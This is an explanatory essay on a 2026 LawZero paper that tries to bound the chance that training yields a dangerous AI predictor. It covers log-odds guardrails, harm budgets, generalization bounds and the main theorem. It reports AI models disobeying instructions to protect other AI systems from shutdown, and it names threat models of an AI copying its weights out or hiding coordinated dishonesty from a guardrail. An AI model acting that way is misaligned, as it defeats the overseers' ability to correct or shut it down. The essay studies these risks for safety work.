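# Certifying a trained AI predictor with its own estimates: what a formal safety bound has to assume

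## What it means to certify a predictor by its own estimates

A probabilistic predictor is a computer system that takes a question, with some context, and returns a probability. Given the statement "the water in this village well is toxic" and the context that two of the five families drinking from it are ill, it might return 0.3. Weather models do this for narrow questions. Some AI researchers want a neural network that can do it for any statement about the world that a person can write down. They also want the network to check each answer before releasing it, by estimating how much the release would raise the probability of some serious harm. A rule called a guardrail would withhold the answer if the increase were too large.

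The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, but their argument holds only under stated assumptions. Most of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

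### Odds, beliefs and training

A rise from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, while a rise from 50% to 51% barely changes it, yet both are one percentage point. Statisticians therefore often compare probabilities using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, 50% is 0, 1% is about −4.6 and 2% is about −3.9, so doubling the risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Doubling a risk of one in a million also adds about 0.7. A guardrail that limits the rise in log-odds thus limits the factor by which an answer multiplies a small risk, however small that risk was.

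Suppose that one well in ten in the district is toxic, and that a test comes up positive for 80% of toxic wells and 20% of clean ones. Before the test, the probability that a given well is toxic is 10%, which is the prior. After a positive result, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 80/20, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%, which is the posterior. Even if the well is clean, 31% is the right answer given the prior and the test result. Bengio and colleagues use the word "honest" in this sense. An honest predictor can be wrong, but it gives the probability that the prior and the data imply and does not adjust it for its effect on anyone.

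In this design, the prior covers whole causal models of the world, which are roughly computer programs that specify what causes what, and a large dataset takes the place of the test. The result is the exact posterior, P_n. Nobody can compute it at that scale, so a network, Q, has to approximate it.

Training uses a loss to measure how far the network still is from its target. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that equals zero at the honest posterior and nowhere else. A developer can use such a loss without knowing the posterior beforehand, just as one can fit a line by least squares without already knowing the line. But a loss combines errors on many questions into one number, so two predictors with the same loss can differ in safety. Suppose the honest posterior gives 0.31 and 0.90 on two questions, and the loss is the sum of the squared gaps. A predictor that answers 0.31 and 0.70 has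 a loss of 0.04, and so does one that answers 0.11 and 0.90. If the first question is whether the well is toxic, only the second predictor understates that danger.

Data can also fit more than one rule. Suppose every toxic well on record is both shallow and near a farm, and every clean one is deep and remote. "Shallow wells are toxic" and "wells near farms are toxic" fit these records equally well. A trained network's prediction for a shallow, remote well then depends on which rule its architecture and training method favor, a tendency that machine-learning researchers call inductive bias. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, describes an ideal system that averages across two theories if they are equally consistent with all past observations. A real network may instead learn only one. If it learns the farm rule, it underestimates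 the danger of every shallow, remote well at once, even if it has no hidden purpose.

The rule it settles on can also vary from run to run. Developers start a network with random weights, feed it data in random order and adjust the weights in small noisy steps, so a second run with different random numbers gives a different predictor. If 3 of every 1,000 runs on the same well records ended with the farm rule alone, a developer who trained once would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of getting a bad predictor. Bengio and colleagues treat training as a probability distribution over predictors at each training step, and their safety claim concerns the share of that distribution that falls on dangerous predictors. Nobody is going to train 1,000 copies of a very large network to measure that share, so it has to be worked out mostly by argument.

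### Two questions about harm

The guardrail checks whether releasing a given answer will do harm. A second check is needed to determine whether training has produced a predictor whose harm estimates can be trusted. The two checks are easy to confuse because both involve the same network.

Suppose that, under the honest posterior, an answer about chemistry raises the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, a rise of 1.1 in log-odds. If the guardrail's limit is 0.5 and the predictor is accurate, the guardrail withholds the answer. But if the predictor puts the risk after release at only 1.2 in 10,000, it computes a rise of 0.18, and the guardrail releases the answer even though its code works as written. Asking the predictor whether it is reliable would not help, because any reassurance would come from the same faulty network.

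Bengio and colleagues therefore base the certificate on how training produces the predictor, while the guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to decide which answers go out. They call a predictor dangerous if, according to the honest posterior, deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit. They then show that the chance of obtaining a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of such predictors among randomly initialized networks of similar loss, times the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

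The guardrail's question, whether an action proposed by an AI agent is likely to cause harm, came first. Bengio poses it in *Introducing LawZero*, where he dates his change of research direction to 2023. An agent here is a system that acts on its own towards a goal, and an oracle is one that only answers questions. In August 2024 he and several co-authors published "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?", which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The title takes a Bayesian oracle as given. In February 2025 Bengio and a dozen co-authors proposed building a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. Their paper, which LawZero lists among its publications, argued that AI agents bring risks ranging from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control. The 2026 paper asks whether training can be expected to produce such an oracle without passing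 through dangerous versions on the way. LawZero announced it on July 2, 2026, and a revised text followed on July 14.

Existing language models may be unsuitable as the predictor because of how they are trained. They first learn to imitate human text and then learn from rewards for answers that people approve of. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast, Bengio argued that both stages give a system goals that nobody chose. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation, since companies deliberately train their models to pursue goals. Bengio said that he worries about both, and pointed to models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this behavior hard to explain by reward but easy to explain as a habit copied from humans. He conceded that nobody can guarantee that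 current methods will fail, but he objects that nobody can guarantee they won't, and he regards even a 1% chance of a very bad outcome as unacceptable.

### The Scientist AI in three steps

Before training, a processing step marks each record as either a fact or a claim, and attaches the source and date to claims. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast the fact "Newton has an apple" with the claim "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as facts, and nearly everything else is marked as a claim. If the internet filled up with assertions that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, whereas under this scheme each one is further evidence about the people who make it. The network must still consider the truth of a claim as a possible explanation whenever it learns to explain why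 someone made it. It therefore assigns a probability to "the Earth is flat" even if the data contain only assertions about it.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this step but do not give a finished algorithm. The predictor must learn only from marked data, so a developer would have to train it from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

The predictor's training starts from random weights and moves towards the honest posterior on a fixed dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither end is worrying, because a random network has no coherent goals (a lasting goal takes many coordinated choices, which rarely arise by chance) and the posterior represents the beliefs of an idealized scientist with no stake in the outcome. Trouble could therefore arise only in between. To prevent it, nothing in training may reward, penalize or select a predictor because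 of what its answers would cause after release. The predictor may still forecast those effects. If the effects are later observed, developers may add them to the dataset for a later training run, but may not use them to choose among versions of the current predictor. For hard questions, a companion component proposes sets of intermediate statements, such as the sketch of a proof. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over several sets.

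Ordinary program code that people can audit decides whether to release each answer. It gets the predictor's estimates of the probability of the harmful event with and without the answer being released, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by the limit or more. This assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which would not be true on an emergency medical line. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis.

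The formal argument covers much less than the design. LawZero, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls it a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It addresses the danger that the predictor itself goes wrong in the coordinated way a hidden goal would require. It does not cover people misusing honest answers, which Fornasiere and colleagues expect to address by restricting access and filtering questions such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesize a drug. It also excludes honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, and cases where the honest posterior itself fails to identify a hazard. That last exclusion is large because the honest posterior determines what counts as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also set aside deliberately skewed data, questions designed to fool the predictor, interactions between several predictors,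 and agents built on top of a predictor.

Some of these exclusions bear on the first use LawZero has in mind. Iulian Serban, who directs its research and development, calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", meaning other companies' most capable models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions for which the guardrail's estimate is wrong. He suggests a predictor that also estimates how reliable its own estimates are and rejects questions where reliability is low. This may well help, but the theorem does not include it, and the 2026 paper lists an error estimator for the guardrail as future work.

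### What developers publish now

AI companies argue for the safety of their models differently. Such an argument is commonly called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the stage of training that uses rewards. The guidelines are built around alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

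By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Each stage has several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. During training, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out of their confinement. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it assumes that any given model may be untrustworthy and contains it. LawZero takes nearly the opposite approach, in which Bengio and colleagues try to show that their training method would rarely produce an untrustworthy model.

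Anthropic expresses its published risk judgements in words. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rated an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk" and reported that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Such assessments rest on observations of particular models and can change when a model does something unexpected. A phrase like "very low" does not give readers a probability to compare with a tolerable level of risk. The formal bound has not yet supplied one either, because neither factor in its product is directly computable in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

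## Stating the claim: which harm, what limit and whose probabilities

The bound concerns the chance of obtaining a dangerous predictor, so its meaning depends on which predictors count as dangerous. The designers decide much of this, starting with the choice of a harmful event, H, which has to be a statement that will turn out true or false. Bengio and colleagues give the example that the deployed system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying its weights to an outside server. Another example is that it has concentrated money, computing power or political influence in a single actor beyond a stated threshold.

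Bengio and colleagues do not tell designers which harms to choose. They remark that a definition of harm that stayed sound under strong optimization would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their H can be imperfect because training never rewards the predictor for preventing the event or bringing it about. The choice of H mostly affects the guardrail and the analysis. They say it affects nothing else, but they also require training to give some minimum weight to questions about H, so designers have to choose the event before training starts. A developer who thinks of a new kind of harm later can change the guardrail's code at once, but the predictor may have had little training on questions about it.

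### The effect of one answer

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people read the answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) makes this point about a perfectly contained AI. As a worst case, it assumes that the system wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would eventually get it out. One of the paper's two remedies restricts the system to a limited set of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. Nobody can vet answers in advance for a predictor that takes any question and may return any probability, so Bengio and colleagues need an estimate of harm for each answer as it comes up.

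For an answer q, the guardrail calculates the rise in log-odds as follows, with negative values set to zero:

estimated rise = max(0, log-odds of Q(H | c, release q) − log-odds of Q(H | c, withhold q))

Here c is the situation at the time, which can include earlier questions and answers. The rule for releasing every other answer is the same in both cases, so the difference measures the effect of this answer alone. Because of the zero, an answer that makes harm less likely cannot offset a riskier answer later.

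"Release" in this formula means an intervention, not a piece of evidence. Suppose a hospital publishes a warning about an infection. Anyone who hears of the warning should think it more likely that the infection was already there, but the warning did not cause the infection. If the estimate treated a release as evidence, it would count the dangers that warnings describe as harms the warnings caused. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that supposing a release may change the predictor's probabilities only for later events.

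The answer q also has to account for its own effects. If publishing a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank, q should be a probability that is still accurate after publication. More than one value may meet this condition. A forecast of 5% might leave depositors calm and prove about right, while a forecast of 90% might frighten them into a run that makes it about right too. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to explicit, audited code, which may pick the one with the lower estimated chance of harm.

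The guardrail's limit on this rise is α. The estimated rise is never below zero, so if α were zero, the guardrail would withhold every prediction. A useful system therefore has to tolerate some estimated risk. The result, which Bengio and colleagues call the guardrailed predictor, takes any question and returns either a probability or no prediction.

### From one answer to a whole deployment

With a threshold of 0.5 per answer, five answers that each come in just under it raise the log-odds of H by almost 2.5 if their effects add, which multiplies a small risk by about 12. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the rise in the log-odds over the whole deployment, compared with a system that withholds every answer. They regard its value as a judgement about acceptable risk, which cannot be derived from a theorem.

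Suppose the odds of harm are one in a million if the system releases nothing, and the designers set the budget A_safe to 2.3. Since e^2.3 is about 10, the whole deployment is allowed to raise the odds to about one in 100,000. If the designers expect to release 10,000 answers and divide the budget equally, each answer gets about 0.00023, enough to raise the odds from 1 in a million to about 1.00023 in a million.

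It is hard to see how a neural network could estimate differences this small. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor express each probability to a fixed number of binary places. At 32 places, neighboring values are about 2.3 in ten billion apart, which is as large as the permitted rise itself. Small errors also add up if they are all in the same direction. If the predictor understated every rise in log-odds by 0.00023, the guardrail could allow twice the intended rise each time, and the total could reach 4.6, a hundredfold increase in the odds.

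All of this assumes that the effects of separate answers add up, which may not be true. Suppose two answers each contain half of the recipe for a poison, and either half is useless alone. A guardrail that ignores past answers would estimate almost no rise in the probability of harm from each half and release both. A guardrail that takes the history into account would estimate the effect of the second half given that the first is already public, and might stop it. Bengio and colleagues allow c to include the history but don't require it.

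When a deployment starts by withholding every answer on a list fixed in advance and then releases them one at a time, the changes in log-odds add up exactly to the total change, because each step starts where the previous one ended. In a real deployment, people choose their next question in light of the last answer, and news arrives in between, so successive estimates start from different information. The guardrail's comparison also leaves the release rule running for later answers, whereas the exact sum requires withholding them.

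Bengio and colleagues do not prove that the effects add. They acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, and they require designers to establish, for each deployment, how the per-answer changes relate to the total. If that relation is known and the number of releases is limited, designers could give each answer a fixed share of the total or keep a running budget. Under a running budget, if 9,000 of the 10,000 answers used none of it, the other 1,000 could use 0.0023 each. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, including whether a budget may reset. Resets look risky for lasting effects, because a new budget of 2.3 every week would permit the odds to grow tenfold every week. Under either method, the predictor estimates how much each answer uses.

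### Who judges the danger

To judge whether a predictor is dangerous, Bengio and colleagues take the rise over the whole deployment from the honest posterior, P_n:

actual rise = max(0, log-odds of P_n(H | deploy Q behind its guardrail) − log-odds of P_n(H | withhold every answer))

A predictor is dangerous if this number exceeds A_safe. "Actual" here means actual by the lights of the honest posterior.

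| | Guardrail's check | Definition of danger |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One answer | The whole deployment |
| Source of the probabilities | The predictor, Q | The honest posterior, P_n |
| Comparison | Withholding that answer | Withholding every answer |
| Limit | α | A_safe |
| Result of going over | The guardrail withholds the answer | The predictor counts as dangerous |

A predictor counts as dangerous if its mistakes allow enough harm, whatever its motives. One that has learned only that wells near farms are toxic could meet that definition. Thousands of wrong beliefs about medieval coinage probably wouldn't make a predictor dangerous, because those errors hardly affect H.

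A predictor can understate how much an answer raises the risk, even if it is right about the risk after release, because it can overestimate the risk without release. The chemistry answer raises the chance of a disaster from 1 to 3 in 10,000. If the predictor puts the chance without release at 2.8 in 10,000, it computes a rise of only 0.07 on a natural-log scale, instead of 1.1. Its absolute forecasts would look pessimistic, yet it would release the answer.

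The central difficulty with asking a predictor to certify itself is that Q is the only available estimate of P_n. Under the assumption of guardrail adequacy, a guardrail run on P_n would stay within A_safe, so a predictor can exceed the limit only by departing from P_n. The dangerous departure is an understatement of harm, which would also make the predictor's assessment of its own safety reassuring.

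A predictor's assurance that it is safe is weak evidence if a dangerous predictor would give the same assurance. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 training runs produce a dangerous predictor, and a developer asks the finished network whether its own deployment would stay within the limit. Every dangerous predictor outputs yes, as do 99% of sound ones, while the other 1% raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a yes slightly raises the probability that the predictor is dangerous, from 0.3% to 0.303%. An alarm would merit investigation, though in this example it would always be false. Asking the network for its reasons or its margin of error doesn't solve the problem, because training produced those outputs too.

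So the claim has to be that the training procedure has at most a certain probability of producing a dangerous predictor. To make this concrete, a developer has to specify H, α and A_safe, and say what counts as the whole deployment. The developer's argument must then cover all the predictors that training could have produced, including ones that would give perfectly reassuring answers.

Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* shows how easily the two kinds of trust can be confused. According to the summary published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, because it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This claim depends on another premise in the talk, that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. Read without that premise,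 the claim sounds like trusting the system's word, and if the premise is false, high confidence is no longer a reason to trust an answer.

The claim contains two probabilities that have to be combined. Suppose at most 1 training run in 1,000 yields a dangerous predictor, and every other run keeps the chance of harm to 1 in 100,000. If, in the worst case, a dangerous predictor makes the harm certain, the overall chance of harm could be as high as about 101 in 100,000, with 100 of those coming from the dangerous predictors. Tightening A_safe would barely reduce that overall chance. For the limit of 1 in 100,000 to mean much, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would have to be similarly small, unless there were separate reasons to think that even dangerous predictors seldom cause the harm.

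*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same co-authors, considers a bound on the probability of violating a given safety specification, which the guardrail would estimate afresh in each context. In the paper's 2024 text, the bound applies to the probability of harm at each step under the true theory of the world. That is closer to what the public cares about. If the honest posterior overlooks a hazard, a predictor that faithfully copies the oversight is not dangerous under the 2026 definition, even though the hazard can still cause harm. However, the formula for the earlier bound contains the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. The earlier bound also covers the total probability of harm one step at a time, whereas A_safe covers a whole deployment and only the harm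 that the deployment adds.

### How a sound theorem can certify the wrong thing

The mathematics holds for any H and any A_safe above zero, so designers can't use it to detect a bad choice of either. For example, if H were an asteroid strike that no answer could affect, no predictor would be dangerous, and the certificate would be true but useless. Designers are more likely to make mistakes that are harder to spot than this one.

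Comparing with abstention hides any harm that abstaining causes. Suppose nurses answer a medical phone line and 1 caller in 1,000 dies, while 2 in 1,000 would die if nobody answered. A hospital replaces the nurses with a predictor whose guardrail withholds every answer. The predictor adds no risk over abstention, so it counts as perfectly safe even though the death rate has doubled. The proper baseline here is the service the nurses provided. The same problem arises when a guardrail vets an AI agent's actions, since blocking an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them incomplete. Bengio and colleagues say that such a guardrail needs a conservative default action to fall back on, and somebody has to work out what that is for each task.

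A guardrail can still block a harmful answer when the harm is vaguely worded. Suppose H is "the assistant seriously harms a user", and the posterior gives 80% to a narrow reading, physical injury, and 20% to a wider one that includes financial ruin. An answer leaves the risk of injury at one in a million but raises the risk under the wider reading from one in a million to one in 1,000. Averaged over the two readings, the probability of H rises about 200-fold, or 5.3 in log-odds, and the guardrail withholds the answer. This works only if the predictor does not confidently rule out the reading that the designers meant.

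But a loose reading can also hide a danger. If the wider reading includes annoying a user, and half of all users get annoyed anyway, the averaged probability of H starts at about 10%. An answer that makes injury a thousand times more likely, from one in a million to one in 1,000, then raises the average only to about 10.1%. The log-odds rise by about 0.01, compared with 6.9 for injury alone. Designers who combine several harms into one event face the same problem, because a common harm can mask a rare and much worse one.

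A high background risk is a problem even when H is clearly defined. An A_safe of 2.3 keeps a risk of one in a million from rising above one in 100,000, but it lets a risk of 10% grow to about 53%. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework needs no separate assumption about the background risk, which is true of the theorem. But few people would accept a deployment whose risk could reach 53%, so a designer would do well to state a limit on the total probability as well.

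Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small value, ε, with ε itself, and treat probabilities near 1 in the same way. This can hide increases in the risk of very rare harms. If ε were 1 in 10,000 and a deployment raised the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, both probabilities would become 1 in 10,000, and the hundredfold increase would register as zero. So ε has to be well below the background risk.

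The argument applies least well to harms that a single wrong answer can cause. LawZero stresses that serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and Bengio and colleagues restrict their case to harms that need either many errors by the guardrail or very large ones. Their example of a chatbot that gradually harms many users requires thousands of coordinated errors. But if any one of 1,000 questions could release a complete recipe for a weapon, and a predictor has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each, the chance that it misjudges at least one is 99.996%. Nearly every predictor would then be dangerous, so the bound would still be true but would provide no assurance. Designers can make a harm appear to require coordinated errors by defining H as injury to at least 100 people, but then the certificate does not cover an accident that injures 99.

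Choosing a very strict A_safe does not solve the problem either. Lowering the limit reduces the harm that an acceptable predictor may add, but it also moves more predictors into the dangerous set, which usually weakens the bound on the probability of obtaining one. If 1 in 1,000 predictors can raise the odds of harm tenfold, perhaps 1 in 50 can double them. Bengio and colleagues describe this tradeoff and leave the choice of limit to the designer.

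## Choosing a form of bound

The bound limits the probability that training ends with a dangerous predictor. Training a large network is too complicated to analyze directly, so a proof usually starts from a simpler process, the reference distribution. The mathematician first shows that dangerous predictors are rare under the reference distribution, then limits how far real training can depart from it.

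Suppose a district has 10,000 wells, one of which has a cracked lining, and an inspector visits a single well. If she picked at random, she would visit the cracked one with probability 1 in 10,000. But she prefers wells near the road. If her preferences make no well more than 20 times as likely to be visited as it would be in a random draw, she visits the cracked one with probability at most 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. We can use this bound without knowing her route, but we have to justify the factor of 20.

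Generalization bounds, which come from statistical learning theory, use this logic to limit the error that a trained model makes on new data. Bengio and colleagues use it to limit the share of training runs that end in a dangerous predictor. (Bounds computed from a Bayesian posterior concern the harm that even an honest predictor would miss, and bounds from test counts need failures common enough to turn up in tests.)

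### Generalization bounds

A model usually does better on its training data than on new data, because training selects it for fitting the training data. The gap is easy to limit for a rule fixed before seeing any data. If there are m independent examples and each error lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²). This bound doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training chooses among a vast number of rules after seeing the data, and some rule will look good by luck.

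The Occam bound handles this by dividing up the permitted probability of failure, δ. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each rule h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and lets rule h fail with probability δP(h). The total probability of failure is then at most δ, whichever rule training picks. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

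true error − training error ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra factor for errors with a wider range.

A common choice is to halve a rule's weight for every bit needed to write it down. A rule about toxic wells that takes 20 bits then gets a weight of about one in a million. With 1,000 well records and δ at 1%, the rule's true error rate is at most about 10 percentage points above its error rate on the records. A network with a billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes 4 billion bits. With the same records and δ, the formula gives a gap of at most about 1,177. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning useless, because no error rate can exceed 1 (100%).

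PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single rule with a distribution over rules. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ν‖μ), which measures how far a distribution ν departs from a reference μ. To compute it, one draws items from ν, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each is under ν than under μ, and averages. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In one common form, for eight or more examples and errors between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every ν at once:

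average true error − average training error ≤ √[(KL(ν‖μ) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m]

If ν puts all its weight on one rule, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the formula is nearly the Occam bound again. The analyst has to fix the reference μ before seeing the data, and a good choice makes the bound much tighter. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this to the search for a good prompt, the instruction that a user gives a language model. Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the reference gives all prompts equal probability, the divergence for the chosen one is 541 nats, and 500 test examples limit the gap only to about 0.74. A reference that gives each token in the chosen prompt a probability of about 1 in 10 reduces the divergence to 115 nats and the limit on the gap to about 0.35.

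Every such bound for large language models was vacuous until *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2023), which treats whole documents as the examples. But a training set contains far fewer documents than a model has weights, so Lotfi and colleagues had to compress the models severely, and the compressed models wrote poor text. Their follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts each token as an example and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion weights. Compression is still a weakness. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 covers a version stored at 2 bits per weight, not the original.

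Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. In a typical case they work through, the model has one weight for every 20 training tokens, stored at 3 bits, and a training loss of about 2 nats per token, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 1 in 7. The bound adds about 1.8 nats, so it guarantees an average loss of at most about 3.8 nats, equivalent to a probability of 1 in 45. This is much better than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 11 nats, but it is well above the training loss. The guarantee improves as models grow.

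Other recent bounds are looser still. For Google's Gemma-2B, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a measured loss of 6.43 bits per token and a guarantee of 13.60, against 17.97 for random guessing. For the smaller GPT-2, the guarantee of 14.84 bits is barely better than random guessing at 15.62, and it becomes vacuous with 32,000 calibration tokens instead of 200,000. Researchers have also begun to extend the method beyond text prediction, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

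### Why a small average error is not enough

Even a much tighter generalization bound would not rule out a dangerous predictor. If one question in 10,000 concerns the harmful event, a predictor that gets all of those completely wrong and everything else exactly right has an average error of only 0.0001. Under the Occam formula, reducing the gap to that level for the network of 4 billion bits would take about 1.4 × 10^17 independent examples. The leading term of the newer bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, rather than to its square root, but reducing it to 0.0001 would still take about 28 trillion tokens.

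A developer could ask for a separate guarantee on questions about harm, which would help with the rarity of those questions but not with coordinated errors. For example, two predictors could have the same average error and each misjudge 100 of 10,000 such questions. If one scatters its mistakes over unrelated topics, it would almost certainly judge at least one step of a 100-step plan correctly, and the guardrail would stop the plan. If the other misjudges exactly the 100 steps of one plan, the guardrail would not stop that plan.

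The bounds apply only to data like the training data, but people choose what to ask a deployed system, and some will ask unusual things. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their result limits only the average loss on individual tokens in natural text, and that the quality of what a model generates may matter more. Lotfi and colleagues warn that generalization bounds may miss some properties of language models, such as biases.

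A generalization bound also fits the Scientist AI poorly because it compares performance on old and new data. Bengio and colleagues train the predictor towards a fixed posterior, so it gets closer with more computing power, not more data. They describe this as turning generalization into an optimization problem. They need to know which departures from the posterior are likely to remain after training.

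### A bound for every training step

Bengio and colleagues offer a simple result as a fallback. With enough training, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if guardrail adequacy holds, its deployment eventually falls within the limit A_safe. The result requires no assumption about whether training favors dangerous predictors. But every real training run stops before the predictor reaches the posterior, and the predictor could be dangerous at that point.

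The fallback also seems to need some margin around the guardrail's threshold, α. If an answer's honest rise in log-odds is exactly α, a guardrail that uses the posterior withholds the answer. A guardrail that uses a predictor whose estimate approaches α from below would release it, however accurate the predictor became during training.

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 5.26, covers every training step. In it, μ is the initialization distribution, ν_t is the distribution of predictors after t steps of training, A is the set of dangerous predictors, and B is a loss band. μ(A | B) is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized networks whose loss falls in band B, and ν_t(A | B) is the same share among networks trained for t steps. The dangerous fraction, R_shell, is the largest value of μ(A | B) in any band that random networks can reach. The enrichment factor, C_bad, is a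 number large enough that ν_t(A | B) ≤ C_bad × μ(A | B) in every band and at every step.

The proof starts by splitting the probability of a dangerous predictor according to the band in which training ends up:

ν_t(A) = Σ_B ν_t(A | B) × ν_t(B)

By the definition of C_bad, the trained share in each band is at most C_bad times the initial share:

ν_t(A) ≤ Σ_B C_bad × μ(A | B) × ν_t(B)

No initial share is larger than R_shell, so both constants can move outside the sum:

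ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ_B ν_t(B)

Training always ends in some band, so the remaining sum is 1, which leaves

ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

An invented example with three bands shows how the pieces fit together.

| Loss band | Dangerous at initialization, per million | Factor from training | Dangerous after training, per million | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 5% |
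| Middle | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15% |
| Low | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 80% |

Here R_shell is one in a million, from the middle band, and C_bad is 100, from the low band. The theorem bounds the probability at 100 in a million, while the exact value is about 41 in a million. The bound is loose because it combines the worst value of each quantity, even though the two values come from different bands. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues give a version that bounds each band separately and adds the results.

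The comparison is reasonable mainly because it is made within narrow bands of loss. Hardly any random network has a loss as low as a trained one, so a factor that compared all trained networks with all random ones might have to cover that enormous change. Within a band, both groups have almost the same loss, so training can move predictors from high loss to low loss without worsening the bound. C_bad only has to cover how much training favors dangerous predictors over safe ones of similar loss. The drawback is that R_shell has to be small even in bands that random initialization almost never reaches.

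### How little the theorem requires

With R_shell at one in a million, a 1% guarantee needs a C_bad of at most 10,000. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, which is easy to satisfy. Suppose there are finitely many bands, and dangerous predictors make up at least one in a billion of every band that contains any. Then C_bad can be a billion, because multiplying any such share by a billion gives at least 1, and no share after training can exceed 1. The theorem applies, but it gives an upper bound of at least 1, which every probability already satisfies.

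Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the condition on C_bad is granted. All the assurance therefore has to come from showing that the product is small. To show this, they rely on structural arguments about how rare dangerous predictors are and what training can favor. Someone who doubts the conclusion should concentrate on those arguments and spend little time on the proof.

The theorem also requires that any set of predictors with zero probability at initialization still have zero probability after training. Developers often start some of a network's weights at exactly zero and let training change them, so this condition is worth checking for a particular design. If training could produce predictors that initialization never does, their zero probability at initialization would not limit their probability after training, because multiplying zero by a finite factor still gives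 zero.

The bound also holds for each training step separately, which is weaker than a bound on the whole run. If a developer saves 1,000 versions during training and each is dangerous with probability at most 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one is dangerous could be as high as 1%. That matters if the developer later picks one of the versions to deploy. This design allows picking by a rule such as "lowest loss", but the analysis then has to treat the rule as part of training, because the bound for a fixed step does not automatically cover a step chosen afterwards.

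### Measuring the departure in nats

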